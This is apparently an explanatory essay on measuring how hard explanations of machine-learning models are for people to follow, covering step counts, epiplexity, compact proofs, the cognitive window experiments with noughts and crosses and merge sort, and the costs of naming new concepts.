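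A reader who already has the explanation does not have to search for it, so the logarithm gives far too little weight to the work of following it. If we score the parity accounts in the same way, B gets 320 + log₂ 41, or about 325.4 bits, and C gets 376 + log₂ 6, or about 378.6. B gets the better score even though it takes almost seven times as many steps, because the extra steps add less than 3 bits, under half a character of text. A million steps would add only 20 bits. For a person, time should rise at least in proportion to the number of steps, so a measure of effort for human readers should probably count steps directly. Other researchers have defined an execution cost for logic programs and tested it on people learning a game.

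### Structure that a limited observer can find

Logical depth and Kt assume an observer who can wait as long as necessary. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, impose a time limit instead. They want to measure how much a learner can get out of a set of data, and start from the two-part code. But they allow only hypotheses that a computer can use within T steps, both to assign a probability to any given outcome and to generate new outcomes. For random data X, let P* be the program within this limit that minimises

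|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure the observer can find. The average code length under P*, the second term, is the time-bounded entropy, and covers everything that still looks random to that observer.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. The string has a low Kt because a short, fast program containing the seed prints it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer with limited time and no seed, such strings have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

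A time limit can also increase the structure an observer needs. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton with very simple rules, and an observer with unlimited time needs only those rules to predict it. An observer who can't run them far enough ahead does better by learning which kinds of objects tend to form and how they move, which takes a longer program. Similarly, a reader without the time to follow a network's arithmetic may need extra concepts that a faster reader could do without, and so has a good reason to prefer an explanation longer than the shortest one.

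In the parity network, a time limit has an abrupt effect. If an observer has time to read only five of the six inputs, the last one could still make the output either 0 or 1, so the output looks as random as a coin toss. With time to read the last input and finish the count, the observer can predict every output perfectly using a short program.

This observer resembles a person more than the others do, because its limited resources restrict what it can learn. Finzi and colleagues note that the limit could apply to memory instead of time. But in practice they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks and measure time in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Their simplest estimate is the area between a network's loss curve, which plots its prediction error during training, and its final loss. This measures what a neural network can learn with a given amount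 of computing, but people may find quite different things easy.

A program that finishes in ten steps also scores no better than one of the same length that uses the whole time limit. So epiplexity could help identify explanations that a reader has time to use, but it would not show which of them takes the least work.

### People running models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether the number of operations predicts how well people can work through a model. They rewrote the prediction code for three types of model in plain Python and counted every arithmetic and Boolean operation as the code ran on a given input. In a decision tree, each branch takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path ends there, and deciding which way to go. In one tree, an input that reached its answer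 at depth 5 took 17 operations, and one that reached it at depth 10 took 32.

The researchers recruited 1,000 people online. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. People saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they got worksheets with a blank for every product and sum, so they needed only arithmetic. The researchers had trained the models on made-up data so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The data had two, three or five inputs.

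After giving the model's yes-or-no answer, people had to say what the answer would be if one input changed. For this "what if" question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of 930 people, who had passed a simple addition test and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| Model | Correct simulation | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
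|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Someone guessing would be right half the time. People did statistically better than that on everything except the "what if" questions for the neural network. The difference between logistic regression and the network on simulation could be due to chance. If everyone who failed to work out the answer guessed, about 54% of people simulated the tree correctly without guessing, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These figures are low for tasks that the researchers had already broken down into simple arithmetic.

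People took longer when there were more operations, and this was especially clear for simulation. Some took over 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because the counts covered a narrower range, or because some people hadn't understood the task at all. We would expect more operations to lower accuracy, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. A reader who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 6 steps without an error about 94% of the time, 41 steps about 66%, and 100 steps about 37%.

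Comparing the models also cannot show whether the number of operations itself made the task harder, because every neural network in the study took more operations than every logistic regression. People may have done worse on networks because of the extra operations or because of something else about networks, such as having to carry results from one page to the next. Slack and colleagues tentatively suggest that people struggle to work through models of more than about 100 operations, but the same doubt applies to this limit because only neural networks were that large. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test trees or regressions with equally many operations, but these might have been too big to display.

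The count also gives equal weight to operations that vary widely in difficulty for people. Checking whether a path has ended is a separate instruction for Python, but someone looking at a flow chart can see it at a glance. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 takes most people effort. A count weighted by how long people take to do each kind of operation might predict their times better, and might also predict accuracy.

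A reader's earlier work also matters. People answered the "what if" questions much faster than the first ones, probably because they reused their earlier results. A reader of account C who has just worked out the parity of six inputs needs only one step when one input changes: reversing the answer.

### Proof length

Applying an explanation to one input is a different task from checking that it is true of the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* measures the work of the second task. It uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, and measures the computation needed to verify that figure.

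Checking the parity network by brute force means running it on all 64 inputs at 41 operations each, or 2,624 operations, not counting the comparison with the right answers. Account C implies that only the number of ones matters, which we can confirm by checking that all 36 weights between the inputs and the hidden units equal 1. We then need to run the rest of the network only on the seven possible sums, from 0 to 6, at 11 operations each. This shorter proof takes 36 + 77 = 113 operations. With 20 inputs, it takes 1,219 operations, while brute force takes about 439 million.

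Account D gives no such shortcut, because nothing inside the network corresponds to a running parity. C and D both take 6 steps to apply, but only C makes the proof shorter. Proof length therefore partly reflects how faithful an explanation is to the network's internal steps, unlike a count of the reader's steps on one input.

Gross and colleagues study transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each proof consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The argument is short compared with the program's run, so the researchers approximate the proof's length by the number of floating-point operations the program performs. The table gives three of their 102 proof strategies. They measure understanding by the unexplained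 dimensions, which are the leftover free parameters.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The names refer to how the work grows with vocabulary size, here 64 numbers. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it, and copy whatever they attend to. The cubic proof needs little of this mechanism. It uses the network's overall structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is right on the others too. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed for this first reduction in work was that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The sub-cubic proofs use the full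 account of the mechanism, yet many guarantee much less than 70%, and some almost nothing.

Other evidence, besides the correlation with unexplained dimensions, links shorter proofs to understanding. The parts of the proofs that the researchers could not shorten tended to be those they did not understand, such as exactly how the network copies a number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also tighter when the simplified picture of the attention mechanism was closer to the real mechanism. Gross describes a similar experience with a network that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. Whenever Gross could not shorten a proof, it turned out that Gross had not understood something about the network.

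However, part of a proof's length has little to do with understanding. A network contains many small, apparently random numbers whose effects mostly cancel out. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, unless it computes their combined effect directly. When the researchers simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross compares this to explaining how a person grows and also having to show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison. Most readers asking how a network works do not want that much assurance.

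Even the shorter proofs here take about two million operations, so they are meant for a computer to check. Gross counts only the time needed to check a proof, not the time spent finding it or studying the network. That is reasonable for comparing finished explanations, and step counts for human readers leave out the same work. Later studies extended the method to modular addition and related tasks, and according to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have so far written these proofs by hand.

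### The trace or the weights

In the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross uses the full trace of the network's run on every input as the brute-force baseline and looks for explanations that shorten it. People who think of explanations as compressed networks usually start from the list of weights instead.

In an online discussion, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq argued that it was premature to worry about how an explanation's length trades off against its completeness. Bushnaq did not understand how GPT-4 could talk at all, much as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla could move. The scholar needs to know how a combustion engine works and has no use for a description of every plate and cable. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent for language models, a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand.

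A member of the compact-proofs team replied that a list of parts is "the wrong 'length'" to start from, and that the right one is the trace of the network's run on all its training data. A scholar who knew how sparks form and how gasoline ignites could follow a frame-by-frame description of a moving car, and would eventually accept that it can move. The only remaining problem would be fitting the whole explanation in the scholar's head at once. People already understand the building blocks of neural networks, which are floating-point operations.

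Gross makes the same argument in the interview, and Filan objects that the proofs seem mostly to compress the network itself. Gross replies with an example in which researchers replace part of a network with a much wider version that has only a few units active on any input. The wider version has more weights, so its description is longer, but there is less work to do on each input, so the trace can be shorter. Interpretability researchers often use such wide, sparse replacements and find them easier to understand. Gross also points out that "it computes max" is an excellent compression of a network that always finds the largest number, but doesn't explain how the network finds it.

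The trace seems the better baseline for measuring a reader's effort, since a reader can't predict anything from a list of weights without running the network. But a person could check a trace line by line, with a low peak load on working memory, and still have no idea how the network produces language. The reply to Bushnaq treats this problem as a leftover, though it may be the main difficulty. The full trace also gets longer with the data it covers, so doubling the data doubles the trace even if the network stays the same.

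The parity network has 48 weights and thresholds. Tracing it takes 41 operations for one input and 2,624 for all of them. A reader who wants to predict a single output can use account C, which takes 6 steps instead of the trace's 41. Making sure that C is true of the network takes 113 operations with the proof, compared with 2,624 by tracing every input.

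## A cost formula tested on people learning a game

The people who ran models by hand in the experiments above could see every weight and branch. A learner has a harder job, because they must use the explanation when it is no longer in front of them. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) proposed conditions under which an explanation should help or harm such a learner, and tested them on people learning a game. Their formula is the fullest attempt to write a reader's burden mathematically, because it gives separate costs to learning an explanation and applying it.

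They measure the effect of an explanation by comparing two groups on new questions:

effect = average accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − average accuracy after studying the examples alone

An explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

The explanations came from MIPlain, a program that learns to win at noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and states its strategy as a logic program, which is a list of if-then rules. Its central concept is a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in one move, the player completes a line. To win in two, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can then block only one pair. To win in three, the player makes a move that creates exactly one pair, so that the opponent's block leads to a position the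 player can win in two. These strategies take one, two and seven rules respectively. MIPlain uses no neural network, so the explanation can match the learned strategy exactly, and any harm it does cannot be due to poor faithfulness.

### The limit on learning

Ai and colleagues assume that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules for one that fits what they have seen. The largest set of possibilities that a group of people can search is

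B = m^n · p^((1+j)n)

where n is the largest number of rules that everyone in the group can grasp, m is the number of templates a rule can follow, j is the largest number of conditions in a template, and p is the number of concepts available to fill it in.

One of MIPlain's templates amounts to "P holds if Q leads to a new position and R is true of that position." If P is "a win in two moves", Q is "a legal move" and R is "two pairs for me and none for my opponent", the template becomes the first rule for two-move wins. To build a rule, a learner picks one of m templates and fills up to 1 + j places, one for the conclusion and j for the conditions. That gives m · p^(1+j) possible rules and (m · p^(1+j))^n possible sets of n rules.

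For a group of students, Ai and colleagues set m = 4, p = 2, j = 2 and n = 4, which gives a limit of B = 4⁴ · 2¹², or just over a million. For people recruited online, they set n = 2, which lowers B to 1,024. The seven rules for three-move wins come from a space of about 34 billion possibilities, far above either limit.

In logarithmic form, this formula is close to description length. Choosing among four templates takes 2 bits and filling three places from two concepts takes 3 more, so each rule needs 5 bits. The limits are then 10 bits for the online group and 20 for the students, and the three-move strategy needs 35. The measure is a human one because the limit depends on the group and the code assumes the concepts that the group's members already have.

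The value p = 2 counts only "a legal move" and "number of pairs". It omits the names that the program gives to its own conclusions, such as "a win in two moves", although these also fill places in the templates. Adding just two such names would raise the students' limit from a million to about four billion. This would not change whether a particular strategy is within the limit, because the same m, p and j appear on both sides of the comparison. The result depends only on whether the strategy has more than n rules.

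### The cost of applying a rule

The second cost concerns someone who has learnt the rules and now has to use them. Ai and colleagues first give a size to each term, which is a statement or part of one. A blank still to be filled in has size 1, and so does the final "true" or "false". A constant has as many units as it has characters. A compound statement has size 1 for its name plus the sizes of everything inside it. The execution cost of a program P on a question q is then

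Cog(P, q) = the sum of the sizes of all the terms evaluated while P answers q

The example is a single move in noughts and crosses. The board has x, x, o in the top row, then e, x, e and o, e, o, where e marks an empty square. Its size is 10, counting nine squares and a name for the board. The question "which position can a move lead to from here?" contains the board, a blank for the new position and the name "move", so its size is 12. The answer replaces the blank with a second board, on which x has taken the middle square of the bottom row and won the game. The completed statement has size 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. With 1 for "true", the total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34.

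The result depends on the notation for the board. Under the same definition, writing "empty" instead of "e" would nearly double the cost of this move, to 66, though nobody would find the move harder. Ai and colleagues ignore such differences and count each mark as one unit.

They also leave out the work inside a basic operation. A player may have to inspect all eight lines to count the pairs on a board, but checking that x has two pairs counts only as a statement of size 13 (10 for the board and 1 each for the name, the player and the number). Like a step count, the total depends on which operations we assume the reader can already do.

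We can calculate the cost of the parity accounts in the same way, again for the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. The input has size 7, and each operation appears twice, once with a blank and once with its answer.

| Account | Operations | Execution cost |
|---|---|---|
| A (table) | look up the row | 19 |
| C (count, then odd or even) | count the ones, check for oddness | 34 |
| D (flip at every one) | six decisions about flipping | 58 |
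| B (hidden units) | count the ones, compare with six thresholds, combine the results | 92 |

The table of outputs has the lowest running cost because finding a row counts as one operation. But someone working from memory would have to learn 64 rules, one for each row, so the limit on learning excludes it. C has a lower cost than D if counting is a basic operation. If the reader has to do five separate additions instead, C's cost is 74, which is higher than D's.

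Ai and colleagues justify the execution cost by arguing that a demanding rule could overflow working memory. But overflow depends on peak load, and the execution cost is a total over the whole run. In the noughts-and-crosses example, a reader who replaces the question with its answer never holds more than 21 units at once. Two such moves in a row would double the total to 68 but leave the maximum at 21. The formula is in effect a count of steps, each weighted by the amount of material it handles.

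### The cognitive window

Together the two costs define what Ai and colleagues call the cognitive window. They make two predictions:

- If the rules belong to a larger space than the group can search, the explanation does harm.
- If the rules cost at least as much to run as solving the problem directly, the explanation does not help.

The idea goes back to Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning. In the slides *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, Ai describes Michie's 1982 "human window" as a balance between memory and computation.

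The researchers define the cost of "solving the problem directly" as the cost of a program that learns from as few basic concepts as possible. For noughts and crosses this is MIGO, an earlier version of MIPlain that includes the concepts of a legal move and a won position, but not of a pair. To find a two-move win, MIGO must search for a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop x from winning. MIPlain avoids this search by counting pairs. For one-move wins the two programs have equivalent rules and equal costs, so the explanation should give no benefit.

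### From noughts and crosses to the Island Game

Ai and colleagues ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Explanations had no consistent effect in any of them. The researchers suggest that the adults knew the game too well to improve much, and that the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the results. The trials are still evidence that the effect is not easy to find.

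The next experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses called the Island Game. It has three islands with three territories each, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to three of the eight winning lines in noughts and crosses and the resources to the other five, so the same strategies work, but few people are likely to recognise them.

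Everyone first learnt the rules and answered 15 test questions, five for each number of moves needed to win. They then answered nine training questions, each time choosing between two moves and finding out which was right. The group given explanations also saw text and pictures derived from MIPlain's rules, showing why the right move worked and where the wrong one led. Finally, everyone answered another 15 questions, which were rotated and flipped versions of the first set.

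The researchers recruited 90 people online. They analysed only the 58 whose first scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, to leave out those who already played well and those who seemed to struggle with the interface. Half of these 58 had received explanations. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Moves needed to win | Rules to learn | Cheaper to run than MIGO's rules? | Prediction | Result (29 people in each group) |
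|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | No benefit | No benefit found |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Benefit possible | Explained group did better (p = 0.028) |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | Harm | Explained group's score fell (p = 0.005) |

All three results fit the window. The researchers repeated the experiment with students on a cognitive systems course at the University of Bamberg, but only nine of the 13 had first scores in the middle range. Seven of these had received explanations and two had not, partly because several participants dropped out. Their scores varied widely, and nine people were too few to settle the question.

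### How much of the window the experiment tests

The limit on learning would be more convincing if the researchers had measured it first and then predicted the harm. Instead, they inferred it from people's difficulty with the three-move strategy in the same experiment, then used it to explain that difficulty. After the final test, 30 of the people recruited online and all 13 students described in writing the strategy behind some of their moves. A complete description of the strategy for three-move wins mentions four conditions about pairs. Hardly any answers covered more than one of these in the online group, or more than two among the students. Ai and colleagues concluded from this that the online group could grasp two rules of the program and the students four. They describe the 30 as a different sub-sample from the 58, but both came from the same 90 recruits, who had seen the same game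 and the same explanations.

The precise limit also hardly matters to the result. The strategies had one, two and seven rules, so any limit from two to six would have given the same three predictions. To locate the limit, an experiment would need strategies with three, four, five and six rules, ideally all equally hard to play. Three-move wins also require people to look further ahead and read a longer explanation, and either could have caused the harm.

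Written answers may be a poor guide to what people have learnt. Explanations helped people use the strategy for two-move wins, yet only two of 37 answers from the explained online group met the standard for a good description of it, as did one of 33 from the self-taught group. Some people can evidently apply a rule, or enough of it to choose well, without being able to write it down. The researchers also list motivation among the things that affect the quality of an answer.

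The harm is also somewhat doubtful. Harm is defined as a difference between people with and without the explanation, but the paper's results section gives p = 0.005 for a fall in the explained group's own score after training. The abstract does report significantly worse performance than unaided learning. Among the online participants who wrote answers, the gap was small. The explained group had been right on 48% of the three-move questions they were asked to describe and the self-taught group on 52%, with 29 answers each. The researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, so these percentages are not a fair sample of the test, but they do not suggest a large effect.

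The evidence for the execution cost is even weaker. It makes a distinct prediction only for one-move wins, where it predicts no effect, and a study with 29 people in each group could easily miss a modest benefit. For three-move wins, MIPlain's rules have a lower execution cost than MIGO's, but this did not protect people from harm. The comparison with MIGO is also questionable. The researchers introduced everyone to the concept of a pair before training, so the self-taught group had the same shortcut as the explained group and may not have solved the problems in MIGO's laborious way.

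The Island Game shows fairly well that an accurate explanation can help people with one part of a task but not help, or perhaps hurt, their performance on another.

### Teaching the parts before the whole

If people can search only a limited space of rules, a teacher could make a hard strategy learnable by teaching part of it first. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, a method of putting a list in order by repeatedly merging shorter lists that are already in order. A program that already has merging can express the rest of the method in three rules using eight concepts. Without merging it needs five rules using six concepts. The researchers compare

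3 · ln 8 ≈ 6.2 and 5 · ln 6 ≈ 9.0

which amounts to comparing 8³ = 512 possibilities with 6⁵ = 7,776. The larger vocabulary is more than offset by the shorter program, so people who learn merging first should find sorting easier.

Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight instead of numbers, so they could not rely on already knowing the order. They used a balance that compared two fruits at a time. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed 79 with middling scores on a reasoning test. These 79 were in four groups of 19 or 20, which differed in whether people learnt merging or sorting first and whether they saw explanations of merging. Task scores measured how closely a person's final order matched the right one.

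People who learnt merging first did better at sorting (p = 0.001). Timing may explain part of this. Everyone took the sorting test last, so those who had learnt sorting first had lessons on merging between their sorting practice and the test. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out.

The explanations themselves had no detectable effect on scores for either merging or sorting. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because applying the learnt rules took no less mental effort than the direct solution. But they had expected explanations of merging to improve sorting, and found no such improvement. As with the one-move wins, the evidence for the merging prediction is that no benefit was found.

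The researchers did find changes in how people sorted. They matched the comparisons each person made between fruits to 24 versions of known sorting methods. Among those who learnt merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient method that splits a list around one of its items, rose from 7 of 20 in practice to 13 in the test. Their quicksort-like attempts scored 0.83 on average, compared with 0.73 for their other attempts. Among those who learnt merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. Those attempts averaged 0.87, and the group's other attempts averaged 0.83, the same as the quicksort-like attempts of the group given explanations.

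The 2022 paper also changes the execution cost by limiting how many terms it includes. The limit represents the capacity of working memory, but the cost is still a sum. In the worked example, which merges the numbers 1 and 0, the first four terms have sizes 15, 15, 29 and 1, for a total of 60. With a limit of four, the cost covers only the operation that puts the two numbers into separate bags, before they are compared. Taken literally, such a limit stops the cost from rising once a rule gets too long, when it ought to show that the reader can no longer cope.

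### Explanations written by a language model

Experts previously had to write templates by hand to turn a logic program into text. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, automated this with a system called LENS. Two language models trained on computer code describe what each rule does, another model turns their descriptions into an explanation for beginners, and a panel of three models rates the result from 1 to 10. The panel rated the LENS explanations higher than those of a model working without the code descriptions, and higher than the handwritten templates from earlier studies. Those studies included the Island Game, where explanations built on such templates had helped people find two-move wins.

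The human trial taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test divides the possible faults into two groups of similar size, so either result eliminates about half. If one of eight gates is faulty, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields about 0.54 bits. The researchers scored each choice by this amount, scaled so that the best available test always earned 1.

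They recruited 150 people and analysed 144: 40 who taught themselves, 62 who read LENS explanations and 42 who read shorter ones by experts. After training on circuits, everyone answered five questions each on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all three. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The panel's high ratings did not correspond to any measurable advantage for learners, so optimising explanations for such ratings may not help people learn.

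Ai and colleagues then analyzed the 56 people who had done better on their first question separately. In this subgroup, people who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who taught themselves (p = 0.046) and those who read LENS explanations (p = 0.038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. But the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and a result from one subgroup among several needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

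They suggest that the LENS explanations were too comprehensive and overwhelmed people, which the texts make believable. The experts used 38 words to tell the reader to note the sizes of the two groups for every possible test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The LENS version takes more than 300 words and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". The instructions to the panel probably encouraged this length, since they listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider. DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the LENS explanations, and a newer model asked to be brief might do better.

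However, the cognitive window cannot account for a difference between these two texts. Its two costs are the number of rules in the logic program and the cost of running them, and the experts and LENS were explaining the same program. Both costs are therefore the same whether people read 38 words or 300. To distinguish the texts, a formula would have to count what the reader sees, including four names that were new to every reader.

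## Familiar concepts and the price of new ones

Counting words or bits would measure the length of the LENS explanation, but "Test Point Evaluator" would count the same as any other three words. A measure that distinguishes familiar terms from new ones has to take into account the reader's library, which is the concepts the reader already knows and can use without a definition.

### Length relative to a library

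For an explanation E and a reader with library K, we can define

L(E | K) = length of the definitions of every concept in E that K lacks + length of the rest of E

in words or bits. If the reader knows all the concepts, the first part is zero. If not, each definition has to use concepts that the reader does know, or that the explanation has already defined. Defining a prime number by its divisors doesn't help someone who has never heard of a divisor, so a reader who lacks several layers of concepts pays for each layer.

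An author can often avoid a definition by writing the concept out in full. Suppose an explanation needs a concept n times. Writing it out costs b each time. Defining it costs d once, and using its name then costs u each time. The definition pays when

d + n·u < n·b

or, provided the name is cheaper than the full version, when n > d / (b − u).

In noughts and crosses, a pair can be described as "two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty", which is 13 words. Putting "a pair is" in front makes a 16-word definition, and each later use of "a pair" adds 2 words. If the concept comes up once, defining it uses 18 words instead of 13. If it comes up twice, defining it uses 20 instead of 26, and the saving grows with every further use. Shorter concepts must come up more often before a definition saves words. For example, a three-word concept with a five-word definition and a one-word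 name saves words only from the third use on.

In the parity network, account C, "count the ones and say whether the count is odd", takes 10 words if the reader knows the concept "odd". If not, we could replace "is odd" with "leaves a remainder when halved", which makes 13 words, or add the definition "odd means leaving a remainder when halved", which makes 17. The definition has d = 7 words, "is odd" has u = 2, and its replacement has b = 5, so adding the definition saves words only if the reader will meet the concept at least three times, for instance in explanations of three parity networks. A reader who doesn't know what a remainder is either would be better off with account D, "start at even and flip at every one". It also contains a technical term, "even", but only as a label for the starting state, so "off" would work as well.

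The same rule applies to steps. In account B, the drop from 41 steps to 16 comes entirely from adding up the inputs once and reusing the sum for all six hidden units. A name used only once can still be worth having if it lets the reader finish one part of an argument and remember only the result while working on the next. The name then lowers the peak load, even though it makes the text longer.

### Named concepts in rules about aliens

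The rule assumes that readers can use a name with little effort as soon as the author has defined it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this assumption in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules by hand, like those that machine-learning systems produce, about what imaginary aliens like to eat. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the alien is grumpy. Participants could not answer from general knowledge, and each question was about a different alien with its own rules. In a second version, the researchers replaced the foods with medicines and the settings with symptoms to make the decisions feel riskier.

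People did three tasks with these rules. In the simulation task, they chose a food that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change that verdict.

The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes over an answer. Two of the experiments, with 117 of these people, were about new concepts. Each set of rules contained one, three or five concepts, which were combinations of conditions such as "calm or nodding". In half of the sets, extra lines at the top named each combination, and the rules used the name. The other half spelled out each combination wherever it applied. The researchers expected names to make people answer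 faster.

The same group had already run a smaller version of the study. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used only the verification task and kept 452 of 600 recruits. The table gives the estimated change in seconds per correct answer in both studies.

| Change to the rules | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicines | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicines |
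|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more concept | +5.9 | +6.0 | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | +7.9 | +13.0 | +15.3 | +11.8 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +0.9 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +2.1 |

Names made people slower in all four cases but did not significantly change their accuracy in either study. Accuracy was slightly higher with names in both domains of the 2019 study (p = 0.09 and 0.22) and slightly lower in the 2018 study. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would probably show up as extra time. People also tended to rate the written-out rules as easier to use, though Lage and colleagues point out that recruits who finish sooner earn more per hour, which may influence such ratings.

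In the 2019 study, a new concept added about 6 seconds and an extra line only about 1, but we can't conclude that a concept is as demanding as six lines. The researchers designed the questions so that people needed every concept to answer them, whereas they could skip any line that plainly didn't apply. In the 2018 study, a concept had only as much effect as 1.4 lines of medical rules or 2.2 lines of recipe rules. The 6-second estimate also combines the named and written-out versions of concepts, so it doesn't measure the effect of naming them.

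New concepts added the 8 to 15 seconds in the fourth row, partly because people had more lines to read. Every named concept has its own line, and the sets contained three concepts on average. Three lines take about 3 seconds at the 2019 rates, which leaves most of the difference unexplained, but 10 or 11 seconds at the 2018 rates, which would explain most of it. Lage and colleagues suggest that names may have made the rules harder to scan, or that people could find an answer in one long line but needed two short ones when the concept had a name. They also wonder whether familiar concepts would have given a different result.

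### Why the result does not count against reuse

Each named concept appeared in the rules only twice. Suppose a name takes one word and a definition takes two words more than the concept. Defining a concept that is used twice then saves words only if the concept is more than four words long. "Calm or nodding" has three, so under the break-even rule concepts like it would not be worth naming, even for a reader who learnt the names instantly.

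People also met each concept for the first time in the question where they had to use it, and the next alien came with different concepts, so nobody practised a fixed set of names before being tested. Some names may also have clashed with what people already knew. In one example from the 2018 study, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing.

Until readers have learnt a name, they have to look back at its definition, which can take longer than reading the concept in full. We can add this to the rule. If each of the first k uses costs u₀ and later uses cost u, the definition pays when

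n > (d + k·(u₀ − u)) / (b − u)

In an invented example, a definition takes 10 seconds to read, the written-out concept takes 5 and a well-learnt name takes 1. If people learn the name at once, it saves time overall from the third use. If they need 8 seconds for each of the first four uses, it saves time only from the tenth. The alien experiments measured people when they were just starting to learn the names, which is when we would expect names to slow them down.

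There is better evidence about the later stages. In experiments by William Chase and Herbert Simon in the 1970s, strong chess players who looked briefly at a position from a real game could rebuild far more of it from memory than beginners could, but this advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Strong players evidently remember familiar groups of pieces as chunks, which they have learned over years of play. People can also start learning chunks much sooner. Wu (2025) reports in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo* that people who respond to a sequence of signals adapt to the chunks in it during the experiment and carry abstract patterns over to new sequences. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which people sometimes worked through a logic program faster when it included intermediate concepts they could recognise.

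None of these studies gives a value for k, the number of uses a reader needs to learn a new concept in an explanation. An experiment could estimate it by keeping the aliens' concepts the same across, say, 50 questions and measuring when readers become faster with the named rules than with the written-out ones.

### Programs that build their own libraries

Computer scientists have turned the break-even rule into a way of finding useful concepts automatically. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that writes short programs to solve problems, looks for pieces that recur in them and turns these pieces into new functions. It picks the library that minimises

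length of the library + total length of the programs, given the library

so a new function is worth adding only if it shortens the programs by more than its own length.

One set of problems had 109 tasks with lists of numbers, such as sorting a list. DreamCoder built a library of about 20 functions for them, many of which use other functions in the library. One finds the nth largest number in a list. A sorting program that uses it needs five function calls and amounts to "take the largest number, then the second largest, and so on". Written with only the operations that DreamCoder started with, the same program takes 32 calls and is hard to understand. But the five-call version is short only for a reader who already knows what the functions do. The function for the nth largest number is built on three further layers of functions, and learning them all just to understand one sorting program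 would not be worth the effort.

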